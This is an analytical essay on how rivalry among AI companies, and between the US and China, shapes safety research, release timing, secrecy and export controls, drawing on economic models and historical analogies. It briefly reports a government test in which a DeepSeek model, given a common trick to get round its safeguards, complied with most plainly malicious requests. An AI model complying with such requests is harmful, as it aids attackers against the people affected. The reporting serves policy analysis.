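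However, most of that shortfall would have disappeared if companies had earned the full social value of their inventions, and racing alone explains a small part of it. This matters for AI safety research because much of it benefits people who never pay the company. Hopenhayn and Squintani describe a 2019 model by Moraga-González and two co-authors in which a merger between rivals reduces crowding into profitable projects but does not get firms to invest enough in the projects society needs most. By that reasoning, weaker competition would not by itself lead companies to fund more safety research.

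### Coding agents

Many AI companies are competing to build software that writes code. In March 2026 OpenAI said it would close Sora, its video-generation app, about six months after launching it. According to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026), Fidji Simo told employees that the company was pausing all "side quests" to focus on coding and other work that makes people more productive. Quartz, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI's executives had called Anthropic's rise a "wake-up call".

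The crowding argument predicts this, since Anthropic was already strong in coding. But Sora also used a lot of computing power and made no profit, and Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that all the frontier companies were short of computing power for both research and customers. A company without rivals might have closed Sora for these reasons too. OpenAI also did not give up all its distant projects. The newsletter article *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reported that the Sora team would move to robotics and world models, which are AI systems that simulate how an environment behaves.

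A company can sell coding agents and also use them to build its next model. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) call this advantage an intelligence feedback loop in *AI Safety and Competition*. A video generator can earn money too, but it does little to speed up research. If the benefit of being first comes mainly from automated AI research, a company afraid of losing is likely to move people and chips to that work, even when another product would be more useful to the public.

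Outsiders cannot tell how much rivalry has changed what AI companies work on, because the companies do not publish how they divide their research budgets. The evidence is mostly product launches and shutdowns, and statements by executives who want investors to think their company is focused.

### A narrower field

*Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026) reports that papers about language models account for nearly all the recent growth in software engineering publications, and that more than nine in ten of them address problems researchers were already studying with earlier AI techniques. It suggests, without claiming proof, that benchmarks and visible gains may make some problems look easier to publish on. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) describes computer science as converging on deep learning and generative AI, but reports that the range of topics in physics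 and mathematics has hardly changed since 2022.

Both findings concern researchers in general, most of whom do not work for AI companies. A field can also narrow without any rivalry, because one technique works far better than the others. Still, the companies influence what other researchers can study, because they build most of the models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from the university's institute for human-centred AI, counted 95 notable models released in 2025. Industry alone produced 87, and universities alone produced one.

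Industry influenced AI research before the present race began. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) summarises earlier studies, which found that 70% of new PhDs went straight into industry and that companies had built all ten of the largest models of 2023. Some of those studies already described AI research as narrowing. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (2025) found that papers funded by large technology companies get more citations than other papers, and cite one another and recent work more.

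### Secrecy and open weights

Companies have become more secretive about their methods. Of the 95 notable models of 2025, 80 came out without their training code, and only four had open-source training code. In 2020 the two groups were about the same size. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter count, the amount of training data or the training time for several of their largest models, according to Stanford HAI.

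Competing AI companies may also publish fewer papers. At five AI conferences, the share of papers with an author from industry has declined since a peak between 2018 and 2021, though *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) found that the remaining industry papers now document their experiments better. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) found some evidence that publication fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. The paper mentions reports that the company was holding back research for competitive reasons, but also notes that the company had changed from a research laboratory into the maker of a product, Gemini.

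Theory suggests that labs will become more secretive as the prize for winning grows. *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) models firms that make a useful discovery partway through a race and must decide whether to reveal it. If the prize is large enough, they keep the discovery secret, which slows innovation for everyone. A large prize therefore discourages labs from publishing in full, which in Gan's model would calm the race by removing the contest for the lead.

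Some companies give their models away. A company that trails the leader but makes its money elsewhere can lower the price the leader can charge by releasing a free model. Meta, which makes its money from advertising, began releasing the parameters of its Llama models in 2023. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in 2024 that open release did not undercut Meta's revenue as it would for closed developers, because Meta's business did not depend on selling access to models. That explains why giving models away cost Meta little, but it does not show that Meta did so to hurt OpenAI. Free models also attract outside programmers who improve them.

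AI companies can respond to a rival's release with a similar one of their own. In August 2025, seven months after DeepSeek released a strong open-weight reasoning model, OpenAI released its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019.

A company can release a model's parameters without explaining how to make the model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies on 100 kinds of disclosure, such as where their training data came from. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential developers of open-weight models, averaged 30 points, below the overall average of about 40.

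### Which safety research companies publish

Strauss and colleagues examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five leading companies and six American universities. About 16% of the companies' papers concerned safety or reliability, compared with 12% of the universities'. If rivalry simply crowded out safety research, the companies' share should have been lower.

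The companies concentrated on testing models and on alignment, which means making a model behave as its developer intends. They published little about what happens once people use the models. Only 4% of their papers covered areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation or persuasion. Six company papers examined harmful influences on users, such as flattery and manipulation, and none studied whether people become addicted to chatbots.

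Strauss and colleagues attribute this partly to commercial incentives, since alignment makes a model easier to sell, while research showing that a product harms its users could help someone sue. They also point to the influence of people who worry most about catastrophic risks, which come from the model itself. Competition cannot explain much of the neglect, because only 6% of the universities' papers dealt with the same areas. The count also leaves out research the companies do not publish.

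### The race to the top

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks competition can also make companies safer. He calls this a race to the top and explains how it is supposed to work in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). When Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, some researchers choose to work there because of it. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Rivals can also use safety techniques that Anthropic has published.

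Amodei stresses that this strategy differs from hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he admits that it works best for the leading company, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". A company that wants to set an example therefore has a reason to stay ahead, which pushes its rivals to go faster. Amodei believes Anthropic's record justifies the strategy, but he doesn't estimate how much it improves practices or how much it speeds up the field, so readers cannot tell whether the improvement outweighs the lost time.

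Safety policies are the most obvious test of Amodei's account. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, Google DeepMind in May 2024, and other companies later. That order fits his account, but governments were also pushing for such policies. Britain had asked companies to describe theirs before its AI summit in November 2023, and sixteen companies promised to publish them at a second summit in Seoul in May 2024. The escape clauses described earlier, which let a company relax its safeguards if a rival is careless, spread along with the policies, and Anthropic later dropped its promise to pause.

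The average score in the transparency index was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 40 in 2025. Much of the rise in 2024 came from a change of method. The researchers asked companies to report on themselves, and the companies revealed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 points. Part of the fall in 2025 also came from a change of method, since the questions were different and in some ways harder. But some companies did become more secretive. In 2024 AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed how much computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

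The five large companies in the index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, all scored near the middle. Wan and colleagues infer that these companies want to avoid a bad ranking but gain little from a very good one, a much weaker incentive than a race to the top. Recruits and journalists have little reason to single out a company that is no worse than its rivals. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, which can ask detailed questions before they buy.

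AI companies report the results of safety tests inconsistently. They usually report how their models do on tests of ability, but Stanford HAI found that they rarely report results on standard tests of responsible AI, which cover matters such as fairness and privacy. A customer who wanted to reward the safest model would struggle to identify it.

### Releasing early, or waiting for a rival's accident

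Choi and colleagues ask when competition makes companies release AI too soon. In their model, two companies each have a new product that may be unsafe, and each can release it now or spend a period testing it. Releasing a product reveals whether it is safe, and the company withdraws it if it is not.

Suppose two companies are developing a product that has a 20% chance of being unsafe. A safe product earns 1 per period if it has the market to itself, and an unsafe one costs its maker 5 in liability. Releasing it untested therefore loses an average of 0.2 in the first period (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2). If tests always find the fault, the companies would earn the most in total if both waited for the test results.

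But a company that releases first keeps more than half of the market later. If it keeps 80% and both products are safe, it is 0.3 better off than with an even split. The probability that both are safe is 64% if their faults are unrelated, and 80% if the products are so similar that either both are safe or neither is. The table shows the average gain from releasing first and what the companies do.

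| Market share the first company keeps | Unrelated faults | Identical faults |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.064: both test | 0.080: both test |
| 80% | 0.192: both test or both release | 0.240: both release untested |

If the gain is 0.240, each company releases without testing, whatever its rival does. At a gain of 0.192, a company that releases alone gains less than the 0.2 it loses. But if its rival also releases, the two share the market and each loses only 0.1, so each will release if it expects the other to. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom driven by the fear of missing out, and a rumour alone could start it.

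Competition can also make companies wait too long to release products. If tests are unreliable and the products are similar, a company learns most about whether its own product is safe by watching what happens to a rival's. Each company then hopes the other will go first, even when both would earn more by releasing immediately. As the danger increases, companies in the model go from releasing too early to waiting too long, and finally to a point where none wants to release early anyway.

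The first company's extra market share can represent a premium that customers pay for a product with a proven record. Customers who prefer safety could therefore make companies release sooner, because a product can only build a record in use. But companies in this model cannot make their products safer by spending more, so it is of little use for understanding competition in safety research. The model also assumes that a company can withdraw a dangerous product before it does further harm, but nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once other people have copies.

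### What car buyers rewarded

Carmakers have competed on safety for much longer than AI companies have. Ford advertised its 1956 models with a safety package called Lifeguard, which included stronger door latches and a steering wheel designed to reduce chest injuries, with seat belts and a padded dashboard as extras. Chevrolet outsold Ford that year, and Ford toned down the campaign. Many people in the industry hastily concluded that safety did not sell, although Chevrolet had also outsold Ford the year before, helped by a popular new engine.

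In 1959 Volvo introduced the modern three-point seat belt and let other carmakers use the patent free. This resembles Amodei's idea that rivals will adopt safety techniques once somebody publishes them. Free access removed one obstacle, but US law still had to require seat belts in new cars from 1968. Even then, only about one American driver in seven wore one in the early 1980s. Use rose to around 90% after states began to make it compulsory in 1984.

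Published crash tests worked better. In 1978 the US government began crashing new cars into a barrier at 35 miles per hour and publishing the results, so buyers could compare models without trusting the manufacturers. In 1994 Charles Kahane, a government statistician, checked the scores against real head-on collisions. When two cars of equal weight collided, the belted driver of the car with a good score was 20–25% less likely to die than the driver of the car with a poor one. Scores improved greatly over those years, though new regulations also contributed.

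When AI developers train models to do well on benchmarks, the high scores may not carry over to abilities the benchmarks don't test. Car manufacturers created the same problem by designing for crash tests. In 2016 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety examined seven small sport utility vehicles that had earned its top rating in a test of the driver's side. Only one would have earned the same rating on the passenger's side, which the institute had not been testing.

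The ratings also encouraged manufacturers to protect car buyers, and for decades American ratings covered only people inside the vehicle. Heavier vehicles protect their occupants but endanger everyone else. The economist Michelle White estimated in 2004 that for every fatal crash the occupants of large vehicles avoided, at least 4.3 additional fatal crashes involved other people. Buyers could see how safe they were and paid for it, and competition for their business made the roads more dangerous for others.

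AI can harm both its customers and other people, and customers have little reason to pay for safeguards that protect only other people. For those safeguards, Amodei's mechanism depends on recruits and journalists who care about the other people. Researchers can influence companies because they are scarce and companies compete to hire them. If AI systems take over more of the research, companies will need fewer recruits, and researchers will lose influence as the models become more dangerous.

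## Whether AI companies compete more with each other than with rival countries

Anthropic and OpenAI compete more closely with each other than with any Chinese company. Yet American politicians and executives often describe AI development as a race between the United States and China. Both descriptions can be right. Rivalry at home can explain why a company hurries today, while competition from China limits how long all the American companies could slow down together. How much governments should fear a Chinese lead depends on what advanced AI can do for an army or a police force, regardless of what motivates the companies.

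### The argument

The case that the companies are mainly racing each other combines five claims.

1. American developers compete mostly with other American companies for customers, staff and capital. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, makes the matching claim about Chinese developers, which fight each other far more than they coordinate against the United States.
2. The leading American companies are closer to each other in capability than to any Chinese company. The main evidence is Epoch AI's index.
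3. Their launches answer each other's launches, as in the code reds described earlier.
4. Companies talk about a race with China when they want lighter regulation or government support. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, and Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* both argue this, and Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* called the race "a convenient fiction".
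5. China mostly wants cheap AI that many people and factories use, and is not sprinting towards human-level general AI (AGI). Graylin thinks so, and so does Dean Ball, who worked on the White House's AI plan and later joined OpenAI, in Hyperdimensional's *The Bitter Lessons*.

People who accept some of these claims may still reject the overall conclusion. Werner believes AI is too powerful to let a rival country have the advantage, and Ball thinks the two countries are in a structural conflict.

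### Customers, capital and computing power

Chinese models are popular with programmers. Graylin reports that in April 2026 four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, were Chinese. They cost about a tenth as much as comparable American models, so their share of revenue is smaller than their share of use. If Chinese models handled 60% of the work at a tenth of the price, they would bring in only 13% of the revenue. American companies also sell little AI in China, where OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services.

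Competition for capital is more clearly domestic. According to Transformer, the Chinese developer Z.ai had raised around $2 billion from private investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. American companies also keep overtaking each other in computing power. Epoch AI found that the size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and that sites built for Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Musk's company have each held the record. Rivals can also be suppliers, since Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Musk's Colossus 1.

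The first claim therefore holds well for capital and chips, but less well for customers who care mainly about price. Those customers matter to American companies that expect to pay for their data centres from future sales.

### How far behind the Chinese models are

Estimates of how far Chinese AI models trail American ones range from about six weeks to 14 months. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier between 2023 and December 2025 was American, and that Chinese models were four to 14 months behind. Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* reported a US Commerce Department estimate of the lag for DeepSeek's V4 Pro. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the anonymous commentator scaling01 (2026), measured the lag of Moonshot's Kimi K3 on two indexes. In late November, *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) put the American lead at nine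 months, up from a range of three to six months.

| What is compared | Source | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese and American models, average for 2023–2025 | Epoch AI | 7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | Commerce Department | about 8 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026, on Epoch AI's index | scaling01 | 4.4–5.3 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026, on the Artificial Analysis index | scaling01 | 1.2–1.6 |
| Best Chinese and American models, November 2026 | Parekh | 9 |

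Most of the disagreement about Kimi K3 comes from the choice of tests. The Artificial Analysis index gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, where Chinese models do well. But in hacking tests by the British and American governments, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

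Some reports give the gap as a percentage, which is harder to interpret because a few per cent on a test can represent a week's progress or a year's, depending on how hard the remaining questions are. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026), and the state newspaper China Daily reported about 3% in October (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026).

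The second claim is true of Anthropic and OpenAI but false of the other American developers. In Epoch AI's August figures, Moonshot was 5.2 points behind Anthropic, while Google was 5.4 points behind, xAI 6.3 and Meta 7.3. Measured by capability, Meta's nearest competitors that month included DeepSeek and Alibaba. Google has since released Gemini 4, and Moonshot has released Kimi K3.1 Pro. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported in December that K3.1 Pro trailed the best closed models by 11 to 12 points on the Artificial Analysis index.

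### The gap in computing power

China is much further behind in computing power than in capability. Huawei's data centre in Horinger has the computing power of roughly 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is about 7% of the capacity of Musk's Colossus 2. The world's largest site had about Horinger's current capacity in August 2024, two years before Horinger did. Epoch AI expects Horinger to grow about 1.7-fold by February 2028. If the capacity of the world's largest site kept doubling every seven months, it would grow almost sixfold over the same period, and Horinger would have around 2% as much.

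China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei is short of chips. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. Advanced AI chips need a special kind of fast memory that China makes in small quantities. Epoch AI projects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much of this memory as Huawei and will get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

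Chinese developers are two years behind in the size of a data centre but only months behind in capability, because they do not depend on Horinger alone. They rent chips abroad, buy smuggled ones, use efficient methods and learn from American models. A follower also needs fewer failed experiments, because the leader has already shown what works.

### DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a free reasoning model about as good as OpenAI's o1, on 20 January 2025. A week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in one day, as investors wondered whether developers would need so many chips. Altman called the new competitor "invigorating" and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model, on 31 January, but Altman had said before R1 came out that o3-mini would be released within a couple of weeks. R1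 is evidence that a Chinese launch can provoke an American company, though, as with the code reds, it is uncertain whether it changed any release dates.

On 16 July 2026, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek's V4. Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after the launch because demand was so high. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Krywko that Moonshot's shortage of computing power makes open weights more attractive, because other companies can run the model on their own machines. Competition among those companies pushes the price towards the cost of running the model, which limits what American companies can charge.

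Three weeks after the Chinese model Kimi K3 worried Silicon Valley, OpenAI slowed its work on Astra over fears about hacking. If fear of China had been OpenAI's main motive, this would have been a bad time to slow down. However, Kimi K3 was far behind at hacking, so OpenAI may have felt safe from China in the area that prompted the delay.

### The China race as a lobbying argument

American fears of losing an AI race date from 2017, when China's government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. According to Transformer, Altman told US intelligence officials that year that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate after a privacy scandal, warned that restricting American innovation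 would let Chinese companies get ahead.

The argument has since been used for many purposes. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a Californian bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 OpenAI sent the government its suggestions for a national AI plan. They mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal, including one to relax copyright rules on training data. After Kimi K3 appeared, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, blamed American regulation and wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race" (ANI's *China's Moonshot AI Launches Kimi K3, Closing AI Gap with US Rivals*, 2026). *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) describes arguments over whether to ban Chinese open models. A ban would also remove the American companies' cheapest competitors.

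These examples show that the argument is useful to companies, but it may still be true. Talk of a race with China also grew after new developments there, such as the 2017 plan and the release of R1, so the timing fits real alarm as well as lobbying. Companies also disagree about how the United States can win. Anthropic says the country should sell China fewer chips, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, says it wins by sharing its technology.

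### The missile gap

The United States has misjudged a rival's technology before. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental missile, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. American intelligence estimated in 1958 that the Soviet Union could have 500 such missiles by 1961 or 1962. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, tended to give higher figures than the Army and Navy. Soviet leaders encouraged American fears by boasting, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on closing the "missile gap".

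In September 1961, after new spy satellites had photographed the Soviet Union, American intelligence cut its estimate of Soviet missiles ready to fire to between 10 and 25. The missile gap was in America's favour, but the Kennedy administration still went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

As with AI, the people who warned of a gap often had something to gain from it, and the warning led to a build-up that continued after the evidence no longer supported it. But Kennedy said America was behind, while most people who invoke the AI race say America is ahead and could lose its lead. They also have better evidence, since anyone can download and test a Chinese open-weight model, and Epoch AI estimates Horinger's capacity partly by looking for cooling equipment in satellite images, though a secret model would be harder to find than a missile base. The danger was also real even though the missile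 race was exaggerated, because even a few Soviet missiles could have destroyed cities.

### What China is trying to build

China's main national plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI, according to Transformer. The plan aims to spread AI through industry. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that the country will explore ways to develop general AI, and the government has not pooled the country's computing power in one project. China also requires its companies to get approval before buying Nvidia's H200 chips, even after Washington allowed their sale. If the Chinese government thought it was a few months from losing a decisive race, it would presumably let its companies buy every chip they could.

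China's AI companies are more ambitious than its government. The heads of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba's AI business have all said they want to build AGI, and a company interested only in cheap, practical tools would be unlikely to train a model as large as Kimi K3. Their modest spending may be due more to a shortage of chips and money than to a lack of interest. If so, selling them more chips would make them behave more like American companies.

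Even if China prefers cheap AI, it still competes with the United States. Ball points out that free Chinese models reduce the profits of American companies, which need those profits to train bigger models. A country that puts slightly weaker AI into all its factories and armed forces might also gain more from AI than a country with the best model but few users.

### The case for a large American lead

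Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) is the fullest statement of the opposing view. Anthropic agrees that "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, and describes an ongoing contest in which it matters greatly whether democracies or authoritarian governments have the best AI. Police states have always needed many people to watch and punish everyone else, and AI could do much of that work. Anthropic also writes that China's army already buys commercial models, including DeepSeek's, to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support hacking.

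Anthropic's best example is its own model, Claude Mythos Preview, which helped the makers of the Firefox browser fix more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, China's government could have used it to break into American infrastructure before anyone had fixed the flaws.

Anthropic also argues that a close contest with China would make AI less safe, because companies in both countries would release models sooner and governments would hesitate to regulate AI. It cites a count that found only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results. In an American government test that used a common trick to get around safeguards, a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

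Anthropic would benefit commercially if the government held back Chinese competitors, though that does not make its argument wrong. A bigger weakness is that its reasoning also applies within the United States. If close competitors cut corners, then Anthropic and OpenAI, which are about level, will push each other to cut corners no matter how far behind China is.

### If the American companies slowed down

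If American companies agreed to slow down and Chinese ones did not, the time China would take to catch up would be the American lead divided by the difference between the two countries' speeds. The table shows results for the 5.2-point lead of August 2026 and for a lead of 14 points, or a year's progress. It assumes that both countries normally advance 14 points a year, close to the 13.8 that scaling01 estimated for Moonshot.

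| American pace (points a year) | Chinese pace (points a year) | Months until level, 5.2-point lead | Months until level, 14-point lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 4.5 | 12 |
| 7 | 14 | 8.9 | 24 |
| 0 | 7 | 8.9 | 24 |
| 7 | 10.5 | 17.8 | 48 |

In the last two rows, Chinese developers slow down half as much as American ones because they depend partly on American progress. One form of this dependence is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic accuses Chinese developers of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect such outputs. Graylin replies that nearly all AI companies distil each other's models, and that China does not need to copy everything because its researchers publish more than 40% of the world's AI papers. Since the autumn of 2025, Chinese models have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index. According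 to scaling01, this could reflect distillation, the general ease of catching up, or training aimed at the tests.

This dispute bears on how much ground American companies would lose to China by slowing down. The more Chinese progress depends on copying, the less China would gain from an American slowdown, because there would be less to copy. The claim that China's success is mostly distillation therefore weakens the claim that America can't safely slow down.

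With the lead they had over China in August 2026, American companies could have halved their pace for nine to 18 months before losing it. That is enough time for a lot of safety research, but far less than the decades some people want. Competition from China therefore limits a long slowdown much more than a short one, even if no American company considers China when it sets a release date.

### Export controls

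Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Someone who fears China can support these controls as a way to keep it behind, and someone who wants American companies to slow down can support them because they give the companies time to do so. Anthropic thinks that stricter enforcement and action against distillation could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months.

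But a national lead of 12 months does not give any one company 12 months to spare. Anthropic cannot use that lead to test a model for longer if OpenAI will release an equally good one next week. Without a common rule, American companies may use the extra time to race each other.

Chinese companies still get access to American chips despite the existing controls. Anthropic cites a criminal case over $2.5 billion worth of servers allegedly diverted to China. It also reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train models on American chips in South-East Asia, which is legal because the rules cover selling chips but not renting them remotely. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips through Malaysia. According to Parekh, the government and the American AI companies acted against smuggling, foreign rental and distillation at the same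 time in November 2026.

Graylin objects that controls push China to make its own chips, which would leave the United States with less influence in future negotiations. He would limit the controls to real military threats. Anthropic answers that China was already spending heavily on its chip industry before the controls began, and still cannot make enough chips. Anthropic's case is stronger for the next few years, because the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research organisation, estimates that selling China three million H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. But if a lack of chips encourages Chinese companies to give their models away, the controls also lead to the release of models that nobody can withdraw.

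### What governments should fear

The strongest fear is that the first country to build AI far beyond human ability would gain a decisive and permanent advantage. The writer Dan Wang, quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, doubts this because Chinese developers are so close behind American ones that they would soon have similar AI, unless the advantage were decisive at once. America's monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. Sam Roggeveen of the Lowy Institute adds that building the atomic bomb first mattered enormously during the Second World War but much less in the Cold War, so the value of a short lead depends on whether the countries are already fighting.

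Militaries also adopt new models slowly. Graylin writes that the Pentagon can take more than 12 months to approve a model for classified work, longer than most estimates of the American lead. But an agency can use a new model for hacking within weeks, and a few months may be long enough to do serious damage.

If the winner's advantage really would be permanent, the countries might have reason to call off a close race. *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) compares the situation to a footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner with a huge head start might run, but two runners at the starting line should agree to go home. If winning is worth 1, losing is worth −3, and calling off the race is worth 0, a country with a probability *p* of winning expects *p* − 3(1 − *p*) from racing, which is positive only if *p*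 is above 75%. Both countries therefore prefer a truce when each has between a 25% and a 75% chance of winning.

Anthropic draws the opposite conclusion, that talks with China will go best when the United States is far ahead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent similarly said in May 2026 that the two countries could agree on a safety protocol only because America was leading, according to Axios. In the footrace example, a large American lead makes China more willing to agree to a truce but removes America's reason to offer one. America would still have a reason if it feared losing control of its own AI, a danger the example leaves out. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that racing makes more sense if each step ahead is worth more than the last, as it might be once AI speeds up AI research.

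A large lead also has dangers. Werner warns that if China's leaders came to believe that falling behind meant permanent subjugation, they might attack the supply of chips from Taiwan to try to stop American progress. The missile gap is a partial precedent. Once both sides knew that the Soviet Union was behind, it secretly put shorter-range missiles in Cuba, partly to make up the difference, and brought the world close to nuclear war.

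### Evidence that would settle the matter

A researcher could study what motivates the companies by comparing how they respond to foreign and domestic models of equal quality. For example, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max and xAI's Grok 4.6 came out ten days apart in August 2026 with almost equal scores on Epoch AI's index. Internal records from OpenAI and Anthropic would show whether they changed their release dates, prices or training plans more after one launch than after the other. One pair would prove little, and the comparison should allow for price and openness, because a cheap or free model threatens sales more than an expensive one wherever it comes from.

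The restrictions of November 2026 provide another test because they made China a weaker competitor without directly changing the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. If the American companies are driven by fear of China, they should slow down as the gap widens, whereas fear of each other should keep them moving at the same pace. The restrictions could also help show how much ground American companies would lose to China by slowing down. If Chinese models improve much more slowly after losing access to American outputs, that would mean they depend heavily on American progress, although the simultaneous loss of chips will make the two causes hard to separate.

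Neither test would show how much governments should fear a Chinese lead. That depends partly on how long an advantage lasts in the fields that matter most to security. Claude Mythos Preview came out in April 2026, and scaling01 expected Moonshot to match its general capability in late December. If a Chinese model takes much longer to match its hacking ability, a lead in AI is worth more to a government than the general indexes suggest.

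## Joint research, shared standards and shared safety testing

Anthropic and OpenAI are close rivals, yet they use the same technical standards, rent computers from some of the same suppliers and have tested each other's models. Cooperation can speed an industry up or slow it down, depending on what the companies share. Sharing basic research, or opening one firm's patents to everyone, usually speeds it up. When firms coordinate research that each could have kept secret, they tend to do less of it. Most cooperation in AI so far has made development faster or left the pace unchanged. Cooperation on safety has found real problems, but there is little to stop a company from ignoring them.

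### Spillovers and joint research

*Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) provides the standard model of joint research. In the model, two firms that make the same product first do research to lower their costs, then compete for customers. Each firm's research also lowers the other's costs, by a fraction β of its own saving. If β is 0.2, research that cuts a firm's own costs by $10 a unit also cuts its rival's by $2.

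Suppose the price is 100 minus the two firms' total output. Each firm's cost is 60 a unit before any research, and research that lowers it by *x* costs 2*x*². After the research is done, firm 1 sells

*q*₁ = [40 + (2 − β)*x*₁ + (2β − 1)*x*₂] / 3

The last term is the effect of the rival's research on firm 1. That research helps firm 1 by lowering its costs by β*x*₂, but hurts it by lowering the rival's costs by *x*₂. In this market a firm's own costs affect its sales twice as much as its rival's costs do. The rival's research therefore helps firm 1 if the spillover, β, is greater than 0.5.

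A firm that decides alone ignores what its research does to its rival. Firms that set their research together, to maximise their joint profit, take it into account. Above the threshold they do more, because each firm's research helps the other. Below it they do less, because much of what one gains is business stolen from the other. The formulas are

- deciding separately: *x* = 40(2 − β) / [18 − (2 − β)(1 + β)]
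- deciding together: *x* = 40(1 + β) / [18 − (1 + β)²]

| Spillover | How the firms decide | Research by each (*x*) | Fall in each firm's unit cost | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Separately | 4.5 | 5.5 | 69.7 |
| 0.2 | Together | 2.9 | 3.5 | 71.0 |
| 0.8 | Separately | 3.0 | 5.5 | 69.7 |
| 0.8 | Together | 4.9 | 8.8 | 67.5 |
| 1 (shared laboratory) | Separately | 2.5 | 5.0 | 70.0 |
| 1 (shared laboratory) | Together | 5.7 | 11.4 | 65.7 |

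Coordination reduces research by about a third and makes customers pay more when each firm's research benefits its rivals only a little, but it increases research by about 60% and makes customers pay less when rivals benefit a lot. The firms' joint profit rises in both cases, so their eagerness to cooperate does not indicate which of these effects cooperation will have.

In the last two rows, the firms share all their results. If each still chooses its own contribution, each relies on the other to fund the research, and costs fall slightly less than if they had never cooperated. If they also agree on contributions, costs fall about twice as much. The firms compete for customers throughout. If they also set their output jointly, at a spillover of 0.8 they would do even more research (5.6), but the price would rise to 74.9.

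The model has two firms, no uncertainty and no prize for finishing first, and d'Aspremont and Jacquemin call it very partial. It is most useful for sorting types of research by how much they leak to competitors. In a correction to the paper, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) suggest that general, early-stage research leaks more than work on a specific product. In AI, a new network design that anyone can copy from a paper is probably above the model's threshold for leakage, and a secret recipe for preparing training data is probably below it. If so, jointly planning basic research would speed up AI development, while jointly planning secret work would slow it down.

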